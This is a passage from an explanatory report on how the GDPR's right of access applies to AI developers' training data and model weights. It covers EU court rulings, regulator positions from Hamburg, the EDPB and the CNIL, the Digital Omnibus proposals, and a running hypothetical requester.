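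Some of the data may also be lost in the meantime. IMY ordered Spotify to give the Austrian complainant the data it "processes" about him. The default storage period was 90 days, so some of what Spotify held in October 2018 had probably been deleted by 2023.

Some complaints raise no legal question that would justify spending years on a formal ruling. IMY (2024) concerned a user whose email program had failed to display the button for verifying a request. Spotify investigated, concluded that nobody else had the problem, and complied. IMY then closed the case without further action.

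The argument against settlement is that it helps only the person who complained. In 2018 Spotify's download tool offered every user the same selection of data. If Spotify had settled with the Austrian complainant by sending him his log files, no authority would have ruled that its description of the tool was unclear, or that the deadline ran from the first request. Spotify did make several improvements while the case was open, some on its own initiative, so a company may fix a general fault without a ruling, but a ruling gives the next complainant something to cite.

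Settlements also leave no record of infringement, because a settled complaint counts as withdrawn. An authority can hold an earlier reprimand against a company, but not an earlier settlement. A company could therefore settle complaints about the same omission year after year and still have each new one treated as a first offence.

Finally, a complainant has to judge whether the offer is good enough. The Dutch user could tell that his first file was incomplete, but Lena could not check a developer's statement about its model in the same way. Accepting the statement would end her case.

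Settlement therefore works best for late replies, lost emails and technical faults, where everyone agrees on what the law requires. It works much less well for disputes about the law itself, such as whether an AI developer must search its training data and what duties it has to people regarding the model's weights. The amicable resolution of a complaint against OpenAI left both questions undecided.

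### Why complaint counts give no failure rate

The 1,280 Irish access complaints can't show how often organisations fail to answer properly, because nobody knows how many access requests people made. According to McGinley, Irish retailers told the authority that they had completed 835 requests in a year. Spotify alone answered more than 750,000 in 13 months. The complaints outnumber the retailers' requests but would be less than 0.2 percent of Spotify's. Neither is the right comparison, but the difference shows how much the complaint rate depends on the unknown total of requests. Complaints could also rise without any change in how organisations behave, because more people know about the right of access or because AI tools make complaints easier to write.

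Some complaints are also unfounded, as the Danish one against Spotify was, and many failures never lead to a complaint. IMY noted receiving only a few complaints about Spotify's handling of access requests. Yet in 2018 anyone who used the download tool got only a partial copy of their data, and IMY later judged the accompanying description too unclear to show that there was more. Some users found out and asked for their log files. The rest had no obvious reason to complain, and neither would people whose AI developer left its training data out of their export.

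## Court rulings on what must be handed over and when a request may be refused

The Court of Justice of the European Union can resolve disputes about the law that settled complaints leave open. A national court that is unsure what an EU law means can ask it. The national court still decides the case, but the Court's answer also binds other courts that face the same issue. Two of the Court's main rulings on access requests are useful here because they concern information that a company had worked out about somebody. Others deal with when a company may refuse a request. None of these rulings concerns trained AI models.

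### What counts as a copy

CRIF is a credit agency that tells its clients whether people are likely to pay their bills. In December 2018, someone asked it for their data, including copies of the emails and database extracts that contained it. CRIF sent a summary, and the person complained to the Austrian data protection authority. The authority rejected the complaint, and the dispute went to court. The Court of Justice had to decide whether a "copy" under Article 15 meant a copy of the documents or only of the data in them.

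In *CRIF* (C-487/21, 4 May 2023), the EU Court of Justice ruled that people are entitled to a faithful and intelligible reproduction of all their personal data. They have no automatic right to the documents containing the data, but the controller must copy an extract, or even a whole document, if the person needs it to exercise their rights effectively. The controller must also take other people's rights into account.

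The reasoning in *CRIF* is easy to apply to training data. Lena would learn nothing from a sheet showing only her phone number, since she already knows it. She needs to see that the number came from the rowing club's page so that she can ask the club to take it down. A developer that finds the passage would therefore probably have to send it to her.

The Court also said that personal data includes information a controller produces by processing other data, such as an assessment of somebody's ability to pay. This is the closest the ruling comes to a trained model. But a credit agency already has its assessment on file when the request arrives, whereas a model that can complete "Lena Hartog, secretary, tel." with the right digits produces them only when somebody enters the prompt. *CRIF* does not settle whether a developer must generate personal data in order to provide a copy of it.

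The best argument that it must is a comparison with compressed files. A compressed customer database is unreadable until a program unpacks it, but a bank could hardly refuse an access request for that reason. However, unpacking a file returns exactly what went in. A model that produces Lena's number with probability 0.66 gets it wrong about a third of the time, and the wrong answers look just like the right one. A printout of a hundred answers would contain her number dozens of times, along with numbers that may belong to strangers, and it is doubtful that this would be a faithful reproduction. The comparison also assumes that the weights contain personal data, which regulators dispute.

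A developer could instead tell Lena which prompts it tried and how often the model produced her number. She would probably find this more useful than the printout, though a test result is not obviously a "copy".

### Explaining an automated decision

The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated the customer's creditworthiness too low in an automated assessment. The customer asked how it had reached that result. The Austrian authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain, and a court agreed, but the customer considered the explanation inadequate. A Vienna court handling enforcement of that ruling asked the Court of Justice what an adequate explanation would contain.

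On 27 February 2025, the Court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to get the result (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, C-203/22). A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. It might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

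That last suggestion matters for AI because it doesn't require anyone to interpret the weights. A lender that uses a model nobody fully understands can still change the applicant's income, run the model again and report whether the decision changes.

However, the ruling interprets the part of Article 15 that covers automated decisions. These are decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A chatbot printing Lena's phone number is not such a decision. If a landlord used the same model to reject her application for a flat with no human involved, she could ask for an explanation of that decision. Article 15 requires the explanation "at least in those cases", so somebody could argue that the requirement extends further, but the Court did not rule that it does.

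Access requests have been effective where companies make automated decisions about people. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) recounts how six Uber drivers asked for their data and for information about how the company's systems handled matching, pricing and ratings. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber and, in a similar case, the ride-hailing company Ola to disclose specified data and explain certain automated systems. In a related case, Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. The court found that Uber had not shown any meaningful human involvement in three of the deactivations. Uber had not heard the drivers or shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to overrule the software.

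The other half of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* is about trade secrets and probably applies more widely. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, rather than simply withhold it. The authority or court then weighs the interests and decides how much the person gets. National law cannot exclude trade secrets from access as a general rule, as an Austrian provision had done.

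The Court drew on the GDPR's preamble, which says that a controller should not refuse all information in order to protect trade secrets. That principle covers the whole right of access, so a developer that regards its choice of training data as secret would probably have to show the relevant part to the authority. It is less certain that the authority would examine it closely, because IMY relied heavily on Spotify's own account of its databases.

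### "We have no index of people"

OpenAI has said that it has no index of the people in its training data. A developer that gives this answer may be relying on Article 11 of the GDPR, which covers controllers that hold personal data without needing to know whose it is.

1. If the controller's purpose does not require it to identify people, it need not keep or collect extra information just to comply with the GDPR.
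2. When somebody makes an access request, the controller has to demonstrate that it is unable to identify that person.
3. It must tell them so, if possible.
4. The right of access then does not apply, unless the person supplies additional information that makes identification possible. According to the preamble, the controller should not refuse to accept such information.

The typical case is a website that records each visitor under a random number stored in their browser. If Lena writes to the site under her own name, its staff cannot tell which record is hers. Her right of access applies again once she sends the random number, because they can then identify her record. Urban and colleagues included such identifiers when they wrote to advertising companies.

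An AI developer has a good case on the first step. It trains on the rowing club's page to improve its model's general abilities, and the secretary's identity doesn't matter for that purpose. Article 11 therefore doesn't require it to build an index of everyone mentioned in its training data. This is sensible, because such an index would amount to a file on a large part of the population and be far more intrusive than the unsorted text.

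The second step is harder because the developer can argue that the text isn't labelled with the people it describes. A search for Lena's name returns text about other people called Lena Hartog, and some passages about her may call her only "the secretary" or "Lena from the club". Somebody would have to work out which passages are about her, and a mistake would mean sending her a stranger's data. The developer can also say, with some justification, that it has never linked any of this text to a person.

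Lena can reply that she has already identified herself. Her letter gives her name, her number and the address of the club's website, where her name appears beside the number. Once the developer finds the passage, there is little doubt about whom it describes. The developer has no quick way to find it, but Article 11 covers only controllers that cannot identify somebody.

Lena's argument seems stronger when the person supplies something distinctive, such as a phone number, because the developer can run a text search for the digits without an index of people. A developer that has not run the search would also struggle to demonstrate that it can't identify the person. The Article 11 argument is more convincing for passages that contain only a common name, or no name at all. Article 11 probably excuses a developer from part of the search, and the developer should then say which part.

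It applies poorly to model weights. Lena has supplied the additional information, because the developer can test the model with her number. But the test may not reveal whether the model has memorised anything, which is a different problem from not knowing whose data it is. Neither *CRIF* nor *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* resolves this problem, since both companies knew whom their data described.

### Searches that take a great deal of work

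Article 15 contains no exception for disproportionate effort, and the EDPB does not accept a general one, so a developer that concedes it could find Lena's data has no such exception to rely on if the search would be burdensome. Other articles do contain one. Under Article 14, an organisation that gets personal data from somewhere else must inform the people concerned, unless this would take disproportionate effort. Article 19 has a similar exception for telling recipients that data has been corrected or erased. These exceptions suggest that the legislators left one out of Article 15 deliberately.

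The two articles also depend on each other in practice. A developer that collects billions of web pages will say that it cannot write to everyone mentioned in them, and Article 14 may well excuse it from doing so. Those people can then learn what it holds about them only by asking. If organisations could also refuse to answer because of the effort involved, those with the most data about strangers could refuse most easily.

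Developers have some support in the GDPR's preamble, which says that data protection is not an absolute right and that authorities must balance it proportionately against other rights. Some legislators have also found an unlimited duty to search unreasonable. The United Kingdom, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, now entitles people only to what a "reasonable and proportionate search" finds. German law has a narrower exception for data that a controller keeps only because of retention rules or as a backup.

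A controller that holds a lot of data about someone may ask them to make their request more specific. This doesn't really fit training data, because the developer holds an enormous quantity of text but perhaps only one sentence about the person making the request.

The Court has been more willing to accept that a controller cannot comply. Its January 2023 ruling on the Austrian postal service (C-154/21) held that people can insist on the names of the organisations that received their data, unless the controller cannot identify them or the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. If the same reasoning applies to the rest of Article 15, a developer that may be unable to search its model's weights reliably has a much stronger ground for refusing to do so than for refusing to search stored training data, which is possible but laborious.

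### Requests in bad faith

Article 12(5) is the main provision on refusing requests. If requests are manifestly unfounded or excessive, "in particular because of their repetitive character", the controller may charge a reasonable fee or refuse to act. The controller must demonstrate this. If it refuses, it must give its reasons within a month and tell the person that they can complain or go to court.

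The wording suggests repeated requests, but in *Brillen Rottler* (C-526/24), decided on 19 March 2026, the Court of Justice of the EU considered whether a first request could be excessive. According to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026), a man living in Austria signed up for the newsletter of a family-run optician in Arnsberg, Germany, and made an access request thirteen days later. The optician refused, citing reports, blog articles and lawyers' newsletters that said he routinely subscribed to companies' newsletters, requested his data and then claimed compensation. The man said his request was legitimate and demanded at least €1,000 for the refusal.

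The Court ruled that a first request can be excessive if the controller proves an abusive intention. The controller must show that the person met the formal conditions for a request but made it to artificially create grounds for compensation, not to learn about the processing or check that it was lawful. A court should consider all the circumstances, including whether the person had to provide the data, why they did so, how soon the request followed and how they behaved. Public information about many earlier requests and claims can count as evidence. The law firm HSF Kramer interprets the ruling to mean that intent matters more than the number of requests, and the blog datenschutz notizen warns companies that this safeguard against abuse remains strictly limited.

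The Court had taken a similar view in October 2023 (C-307/22), when a German patient wanted dental records because of suspected errors in the treatment. It held that the dentist had to provide a first copy free of charge, even though the patient's reason had nothing to do with data protection. A person may therefore request their data to get evidence for a lawsuit. The optician's case was different because, according to the optician, the man had set up the infringement he was complaining about.

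Few requests about training data could fit this pattern. Lena never gave the developer the number on the club's page, so she can't have supplied it to provoke a dispute. Somebody could publish their own details and hope that a developer collected them, but that would be a slow and unreliable way to get €1,000 in compensation. Requests about chatbot accounts are closer to the newsletter case, since anyone can open an account and ask for the data two weeks later. Bufalieri and colleagues did much the same on hundreds of websites, but they wanted the replies for research and were not seeking compensation, so the ruling gives no obvious ground for refusing their requests.

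The Court's ruling on damages mostly helps people who make requests. A breach of the right of access can itself give rise to a claim for damages, as eh.at's *Access, Abuse, Damages* points out. The damage can be non-material, and in principle includes uncertainty about whether a company has processed the person's data. Claimants must prove that they actually suffered damage, and they get nothing if their own conduct was its determining cause. The Court left it to the Arnsberg court to apply these rules to the newsletter subscriber.

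If a developer sent Lena her account data but never searched its training data, she would be left uncertain whether the training data included information about her. She could sue in the Netherlands, where she lives, without waiting for the Irish authority. She would have to show that the developer broke the law and that the uncertainty harmed her, and any compensation might not cover a lawyer's bill.

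### The Digital Omnibus and refusals

The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 would make access requests easier to refuse. Under its version of Article 12(5), a controller could refuse a request if the person abused their GDPR rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". The controller would need only reasonable grounds to believe that a request was excessive. Under the proposed preamble, people should be as specific as possible, and "overly broad and undifferentiated requests" would count as excessive.

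According to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, the practical effect is speculative because the controller would still have to show abuse. Turki reports that researchers for the European Trade Union Institute applied the proposed changes to four past workplace cases, including those against Uber and Ola. They concluded that an employer could resist a request by arguing that the worker wanted evidence for an employment dispute. A refusal on that ground would be hard to reconcile with the Court's ruling on the dental patient.

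The sentence about broad requests could matter more for AI developers. Somebody who asks for everything about them in a developer's training data is making a broad request, and usually has to, because they don't know what the data contains. A developer could have called the request excessive and avoided the search. That comes close to an exception for requests that take too much effort, which Article 15 does not have.

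The member states' drafts moved away from this wording. In February, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) replaced "purposes other than the protection of their data" with a requirement that the controller demonstrate the requester's abusive intention. The Court had already used that test in January 2025, when it ruled that the number of complaints made to a data protection authority does not by itself make them excessive (C-416/23).

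The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, kept the test and added examples of abuse. One, which closely follows *Brillen Rottler*, is a request made only to get compensation for an infringement that the person deliberately provoked. Others are sending large numbers of near-identical requests purely to harm the controller, and offering to withdraw a request in return for some benefit. The draft appears to drop the lower standard of proof and the sentence about broad requests. But it treats a request as abusive if it is made to "adversely affect a judicial procedure". A company in a lawsuit might try to use that against an opponent who was only gathering evidence.

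The Council was due to agree its position that month, but Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the Council reached agreement on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. This position would make it easier to refuse unfounded or excessive access requests, but Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, notes that the Council's press release leaves the extent of the change unclear. The drafts from February to June included the abusive-intention test, so the agreed position probably does too. If so, the Council's Article 12(5) would largely write the Court's existing test into the GDPR, and an ordinary request like Lena's would be no easier to refuse than it is now.

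The same test may also apply to complaints. The Council of the EU's April explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), extends it to requests to data protection authorities, and the June draft includes complaints about controllers. An authority could then refuse a complaint made in bad faith.

### What else the Council would change for AI

The Council decided to keep the existing definition of personal data. Under the Commission's version, information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. A developer without an index could then have argued that its training data was not personal data for it, so it didn't even need Article 11. That argument would have been weak for a page with Lena's full name on it, but stronger for passages that describe someone without naming them.

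A new article on pseudonymised data keeps part of the idea. According to Cornelißen, such data would not count as personal for a third party that cannot identify the people behind it. A developer that bought pseudonymised records for training might then not have to answer access requests from those people. This would not apply to text that the developer copied from the web with the names still in it.

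The Council position also includes a new Article 88 bis on AI. It would confirm that developers can process personal data to build and run AI systems without consent, on the basis of a legitimate interest, unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh it. People could object whatever legal basis the developer relied on. In April the Council's presidency had wanted to drop the Commission's version of this article, partly because data protection authorities already accepted legitimate interest as a possible basis. It also doubted whether developers could technically honour an unconditional right to object. The campaign group noyb says the member states have created "massive loopholes for AI".

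Article 88 bis covers whether training is lawful, which is separate from access. Under the preamble in the June draft, relying on this legal basis leaves the GDPR's other provisions unaffected, so a developer would still have to answer access requests. The right to object also gives people another reason to request access, since it is hard to object to the use of data that a company has not confirmed it holds.

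Under the drafts, a developer that finds sensitive data, such as health information, in a model must remove it. If removal would take disproportionate effort, for instance because the developer would have to re-engineer the model, it can instead prevent the data from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties, for which an output filter might be enough.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament is due to settle its position in February 2027, according to Rudl. In June, a joint draft report by two of its committees largely preserved safeguards for people's rights, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported that the camps in Parliament still disagreed widely in early October. The negotiators could still bring back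 the Commission's wording on broad requests. Until a new text takes effect, a developer that refuses Lena's request must justify the refusal under the current Articles 11 and 12(5).

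## Hamburg and the European Data Protection Board on whether a model contains personal data

If a model's weights contain no personal data, the developer can refuse Lena access to them without relying on Article 11 or Article 12(5). Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, took the position in July 2024 that weights contain none. The EDPB took a different position five months later, and the French authority has since told developers how to answer requests about models that do contain personal data.

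### The Hamburg argument

The HmbBfDI's *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a discussion paper for companies and public authorities, distinguishes an AI system, such as a chatbot with its filters and web search, from the language model inside it. The authority accepts that the system may process personal data but claims that the model stores none.

The Hamburg authority uses the example of the German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" (Mia Müller has lied). A typical tokeniser splits the name into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". None of these tokens refers to a person, and the same "M" appears at the end of "LLM". In some contexts, the weights make "Mü" more likely to be followed by "ller" than by "he", which would complete the word "Mühe" (effort). The authority regards this as a pattern in the language, not as information about a woman called Mia Müller. On this account, a model that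 outputs her name is composing new text rather than retrieving a record as a database would.

The legal half of the argument depends on the GDPR's definition of personal data as information "relating to" a person. The Court of Justice has applied that definition to IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, which all refer to a particular person or to something that belongs to one. The HmbBfDI thinks that neither tokens nor the relationships between them do this, and that it therefore doesn't matter what means anyone might have to identify people from a model.

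The authority knew that researchers had extracted training data from language models, including details about real people, but argued that an output can match the training data by coincidence. It added that extraction takes expertise, that attackers need the original training data to check their results, and that circumventing a developer's safeguards may be a crime in Germany. Under the Court's case law, illegal or disproportionately laborious means of identification don't make a person identifiable. One research team had spent only about $200 on queries, but the authority objected that this figure left out the team's skill and time and the nine terabytes of text it used for comparison.

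If the Hamburg authority is right, nobody can direct an access request at a model. People can still ask for their data in a system's inputs and outputs, and developers must respect people's rights when training on personal data. So even in Hamburg, Lena could ask for the passage from the rowing club's page. The Danish authority had reached the same conclusion about models in October 2023, when it compared models to statistical reports.

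The argument about tokens would also imply that the club's page contains no personal data, because the individual letters on it aren't about anybody either, yet the page is full of personal data. Suppose again that a model gives each token of Lena's number a probability of 0.9 after her name, but not after anyone else's. Those probabilities hardly reflect a general pattern in the Dutch language. The authority's argument is stronger for people who appear once or twice in the training data, because the weights may well retain nothing specific about them.

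The point about coincidence works for some kinds of data but not others. A model that guesses a birthday will sometimes be right, but it would almost never guess eight digits of a phone number. Lena can also recognise her own number without needing nine terabytes of text. The authority advises organisations to install filters against extraction, while doubting that the records an attacker could extract are personal data. The advice is sensible, but it suggests the authority wasn't relying entirely on its own conclusion.

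### The EDPB's test

In September 2024 the Irish authority asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data, noting that national authorities had no common position. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024), adopted on 17 December, answers that such models "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous" and that authorities must assess each one.

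According to the EDPB, a model's weights can absorb information from the training data even if nobody designed the model to reproduce it. Information can relate to a person even when its technical form hides the connection, as long as software can recover it. The model's output may be inaccurate, because the model inferred it statistically, but it may still be personal data. This is close to a direct answer to the Mia Müller example.

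An authority that applied the opinion to the developer of Lena's chatbot would go through roughly these steps.

1. It checks whether the developer trained the model on personal data. The opinion covers only models of that kind.
2. It asks whether the developer designed the model to supply personal data from its training. A model that imitates a particular person's voice is an example, and it cannot be anonymous.
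3. For any other model, it works out which means of obtaining personal data the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. It considers the training data, how the developer released the model, what else people know, the cost and time involved, and the available technology. It also considers people who were never supposed to have access.
4. It assesses how likely those means are to extract personal data directly from the model, with little or no use of the query interface.
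5. It assesses how likely queries are to produce such data, whether or not the user was trying to get it.
6. It accepts the model as anonymous only if both likelihoods are insignificant for every person whose data went into the training.

The developer has to supply the evidence, including records of who tested the model, how they tested it and what they found. Passing a test against a known attack shows only that the model resists that attack. If the authority cannot confirm that the developer took effective measures, it may conclude that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance with the GDPR. The EDPB counts uncertainty against the developer, whereas the HmbBfDI treated the difficulty of proving memorisation as a reason to doubt that a model stores personal data.

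An output filter can help with the fifth step but may not help with the fourth, since anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filter. The authority may therefore reach different conclusions about a model that anyone can use and one that only a company's employees can use. It may also revise its conclusion about the same model as extraction methods improve.

The sixth step is very strict. A general chatbot would presumably fail it if it reliably gave one living politician's date of birth from its weights. This strictness also limits the test's use to Lena, because a model can fail because of data about a president and retain nothing about the secretary of a rowing club. A finding that a model isn't anonymous therefore means only that the GDPR applies to it. The opinion provides a framework for deciding whether it applies, but doesn't explain how a developer should then answer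 an access request.

### Does the encoding matter, or the user?

Nolte and colleagues reply to the Hamburg and Danish authorities that the format of information is irrelevant under the GDPR. A JPEG file is a series of numbers until a program opens it, yet a photograph of somebody is personal data. They add that users can type a name into a model and get an answer about that person, which they can't do with a statistical report, and that partly wrong details may still identify someone. They also argue that the GPT-J experiment shows the model had stored the president's name.

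The HmbBfDI had anticipated a version of the point about format. It wrote that no key can restore a model's training data the way a key restores all of an encrypted text. This is true, but Lena is asking for only one phone number. The JPEG comparison shows that being numbers doesn't stop weights from being personal data. But neither that comparison nor an experiment about a president can show that a particular model has retained a particular person's details.

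They also take the EDPB's opinion to imply that most models trained on personal data are themselves personal data, but the EDPB says only that most will need a thorough evaluation before an authority can decide.

David Rosenthal of the Swiss law firm Vischer disagrees both with the HmbBfDI and with people who treat every language model as personal data. In *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), he argues that whether a model contains personal data depends on who writes the prompts and who sees the outputs. If nobody who has the model can reasonably be expected to enter a prompt that brings out personal data, then in his view the model contains none for those people.

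Rosenthal would ask who uses the model, whether they are reasonably likely to prompt it in a way that produces personal data they didn't supply, and whether the output stays the same when the wording of the prompt changes. The last question is meant to separate what the model has retained from what it makes up. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, consistently gave the privacy campaigner Max Schrems a birth date in October 1987, but the day was the 3rd, the 9th or the 14th depending on a setting that controls randomness. Rosenthal concludes that the model had retained the month but not the day. The full date would then be personal data in the output but not in the model.

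This approach gives a sensible result for a company that uses a language model only to translate letters. The letters may contain personal data, but the company supplied it and gets nothing about Lena from the weights. The result is less convincing for a public chatbot. VISCHER expects the provider to foresee questions about public figures, but suggests the provider could say its model contains no personal data about anybody else until it emerges that users ask about them. Asking a chatbot how to reach a rowing club's secretary is ordinary, so a provider would be unwise to rely on this argument in Lena's case.

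Rosenthal also regards direct analysis of the weights as irrelevant, because users normally have access only through prompts. The EDPB, however, requires authorities to consider direct access. The two approaches may not differ much in practice for a model behind a chat interface, but a developer that publishes the weights can't predict what people will do with them.

### Data that is personal for one holder only

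The Court of Justice has since ruled on whether the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the EU's Single Resolution Board (SRB) invited shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, that the SRB had not told them it would share comments with Deloitte.

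The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), delivered on 4 September, held that pseudonymised data is not necessarily personal data "in all cases and for every person". The law firm blog Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) quotes the Court's reasoning that the rule about means reasonably likely to be used to identify someone would have no practical effect if such data were always personal for everyone. The case concerned the data protection law for EU institutions, but the full text on the legal database Lexploria confirms that the definition of personal data is essentially the same as in the GDPR.

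The comments were still personal data for the SRB, which could match the codes to names. They might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could not undo the pseudonymisation and the measures also prevented it from working out who wrote a comment by other means, such as cross-checking. The Court held that the SRB could not rely on Deloitte's position, because the duty to inform people about recipients depends on whom the controller could identify when it collected the data. The Court set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back.

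This supports Rosenthal's general approach and rules out the argument that data is personal for everyone once one organisation can identify the person. But it is of limited help to AI developers. A developer that keeps its training data is in much the same position as the SRB, because it holds the names. A firm that downloads the weights looks more like Deloitte, but Deloitte received comments with the names removed. If a model completes "Lena Hartog, secretary, tel." with her number, anyone who types her name has identified her.

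The judgment also weakens the HmbBfDI's argument about the words "relating to". The Court repeated that information relates to a person if it is linked to them by its content, purpose or effect, and added that content alone can be enough. A phone number that a model reliably produces after one person's name seems to be linked to that person by its content. However, the judges weren't considering AI models, and someone could still argue that the link exists only once the model outputs the number.

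### Song lyrics and photographs

Copyright courts have had to decide whether weights can hold a copy of a work. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a German music rights organisation sued over song lyrics. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court ruled on 11 November 2025 that both memorising lyrics in a model and delivering them to a user are acts of reproduction. The German exception for text and data mining covered the copies OpenAI made to assemble its training data, but not the memorisation.

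OpenAI argued that GEMA needed to identify specific data in the model, but the court disagreed, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. Simple requests for the text or refrain of a named song had produced the lyrics, which were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. The translated judgment in Taylor Wessing (2025) describes the lyrics as "reproducibly fixed in the models" and leaves open how memorisation works in detail. The court also rejected OpenAI's argument that users alone were responsible for the outputs, according to CMS's summary of the case.

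London's High Court had reached the opposite conclusion about weights days earlier. According to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*, it held that Stability AI's image model was not an "infringing copy" of Getty Images' photographs, because the weights do not contain or reproduce them. OpenAI decided to appeal the Munich judgment, which is a first-instance decision. The appeal will probably focus on whether memorisation counts as reproduction, according to MLex's *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question*.

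Neither ruling settles what a developer owes Lena. Copyright protects creative expression, which doesn't include a phone number. A model that paraphrased the club's page might not infringe copyright but still reveal who the secretary is and how to reach her. A model could also contain many copyrighted songs without containing anything about her. Copyright law has no equivalent of the test for whether someone is identifiable by means reasonably likely to be used, and the London court applied the law of a country outside the EU.

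The Munich court's treatment of the evidence is more useful. The court inferred what the model contained from its answers to ordinary questions, and didn't expect GEMA to find the lyrics in the weights. A data protection authority could reason the same way about a phone number. This would be harder with a short or common detail, such as a first name or a year of birth, which a model could easily produce by chance. The lyrics were also presumably widely available online, unlike the secretary's number.

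### What the French authority asks of developers

Developers have to answer access requests while this remains unsettled. The most detailed advice for them is *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), which the CNIL, the French data protection authority, published in January. It follows the EDPB's opinion, so people's rights extend to the training data and to any model that isn't anonymous. The CNIL thinks large language models trained on public sources generally aren't anonymous, because they can provide information about people, especially public figures.

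It treats requests about training data as fairly similar to requests about any other large dataset. A developer that relies on Article 11 does not have to keep names, faces or the training data just to answer future requests. But it should tell people what would help it find them, such as a username, an image or a web address. If it has too much text to search by keyword, it could index the addresses of the pages it collected and ask people where their data appeared. Lena could then send the address of the club's contact page, and the developer would find the passage with one lookup.

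The copy should include any labels or other information the developer attached to the data, in a form people can understand. The developer doesn't have to record the address of every page, but it must document its sources well enough to let people exercise their rights.

Requests about the model are harder, and the CNIL wants "realistic and proportionate solutions" for them. It accepts that a developer generally can't find everything a model has memorised about somebody without that person's help. The developer may ask for prompts that the person thinks will reveal their data. It should also have its own procedure for querying the model with carefully chosen prompts. If it still has the training data, it can first search it for the person and then test whether the model reproduces what the search found. If it has deleted the data, it can at least use the kinds of text it trained on to work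 out what the model might have retained.

What the developer should tell the person depends on the result.

| What the developer finds | What the CNIL expects it to say |
| --- | --- |
| The model has memorised the person's data | Confirmation, with examples of outputs that contain the data if the person asked for a copy |
| Tests can neither confirm nor exclude memorisation | That the model may have memorised training data about them |
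| The same, but the developer still has the person's training data | That it used their data for training, and that the model may have retained it |

The developer should also say whether it took the request to cover the training data, the model or both. A similar explanation would have prevented some of the trouble with Spotify's data layers. The CNIL also warns that a detail in a chatbot's answer may come from a web search or a connected database instead of the model.

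The CNIL allows developers to take disproportionate complexity and cost into account, although Article 15 has no such exception. However, its examples of excessive cost concern erasure. A developer could in principle refuse to remove a public figure from a large language model that correctly describes the person's official role, because retraining would cost too much. But if an insurer's model reveals what somebody received for a claim, the developer must propose a solution, which could mean retraining from time to time and filtering the outputs in between. The CNIL prefers filters that block personal data in general to a list of people who have objected, since such a list may change the outputs in ways that reveal who is on it.

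For access requests, the allowances for developers come mostly from Article 11 and from the limits of what current methods can detect. The guidance offers little support for refusing to run a few dozen prompts because of the cost. The CNIL also says its position holds only for the current state of the art, so developers may later have to grant requests they can refuse now.

The procedure works best for developers that keep their training data, because they can give the model the words before Lena's number and see how it continues. A developer that deletes the data has less to search and less to disclose. The CNIL's approach is also only guidance, and the Irish authority, which would handle Lena's complaint, doesn't have to follow it.

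### Three answers to Lena's request

Lena sends the same letter to several organisations. She gives her name, her number and the address of the club's page, and asks what they hold about her, including in any AI model.

A translation agency that runs a downloaded language model on its own server tells Lena that it holds no data about her. On Rosenthal's view this is correct, provided she doesn't appear in the texts the agency translates or in its logs. The developer of the chatbot would have much more trouble defending the same reply. Under the EDPB's test, the developer would have to show that nobody is reasonably likely to extract personal data about anyone from its model, and Lena could ask to see how it had tested that.

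If the developer follows the HmbBfDI, its reply covers only inputs and outputs. It searches its conversation logs and sends her any answer in which the chatbot gave out her number, with the other user's details removed. It also sends her the passage from the training data that contains her number, if it still has a copy. It doesn't test the model, because in the HmbBfDI's view the model contains no personal data. If no one has asked for her number yet, or the logs have expired, she doesn't find out what the chatbot would output if someone asked for it.

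A developer that follows the CNIL looks up the club's page, gives the model the text that precedes the number, and tries other wordings. VISCHER's *The right of access to large language models* (2024) also recommends varying the spelling of the name, since GPT-4o gave a birthday with much higher confidence for "Maximilian Schrems" than for "Max". If the right digits keep appearing, the developer confirms that the model has memorised them and sends Lena examples. If they don't, it tells her that it trained the model on the club's page and that the model may have retained her number. VISCHER expects that models hold data about relatively few people and that most replies will be negative. Most people who ask would therefore be told only that the model may have retained their data, and they would get the same answer whether the model had retained nothing about them or the developer had tried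 the wrong prompts.

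## Testing what a model has memorised about a named person

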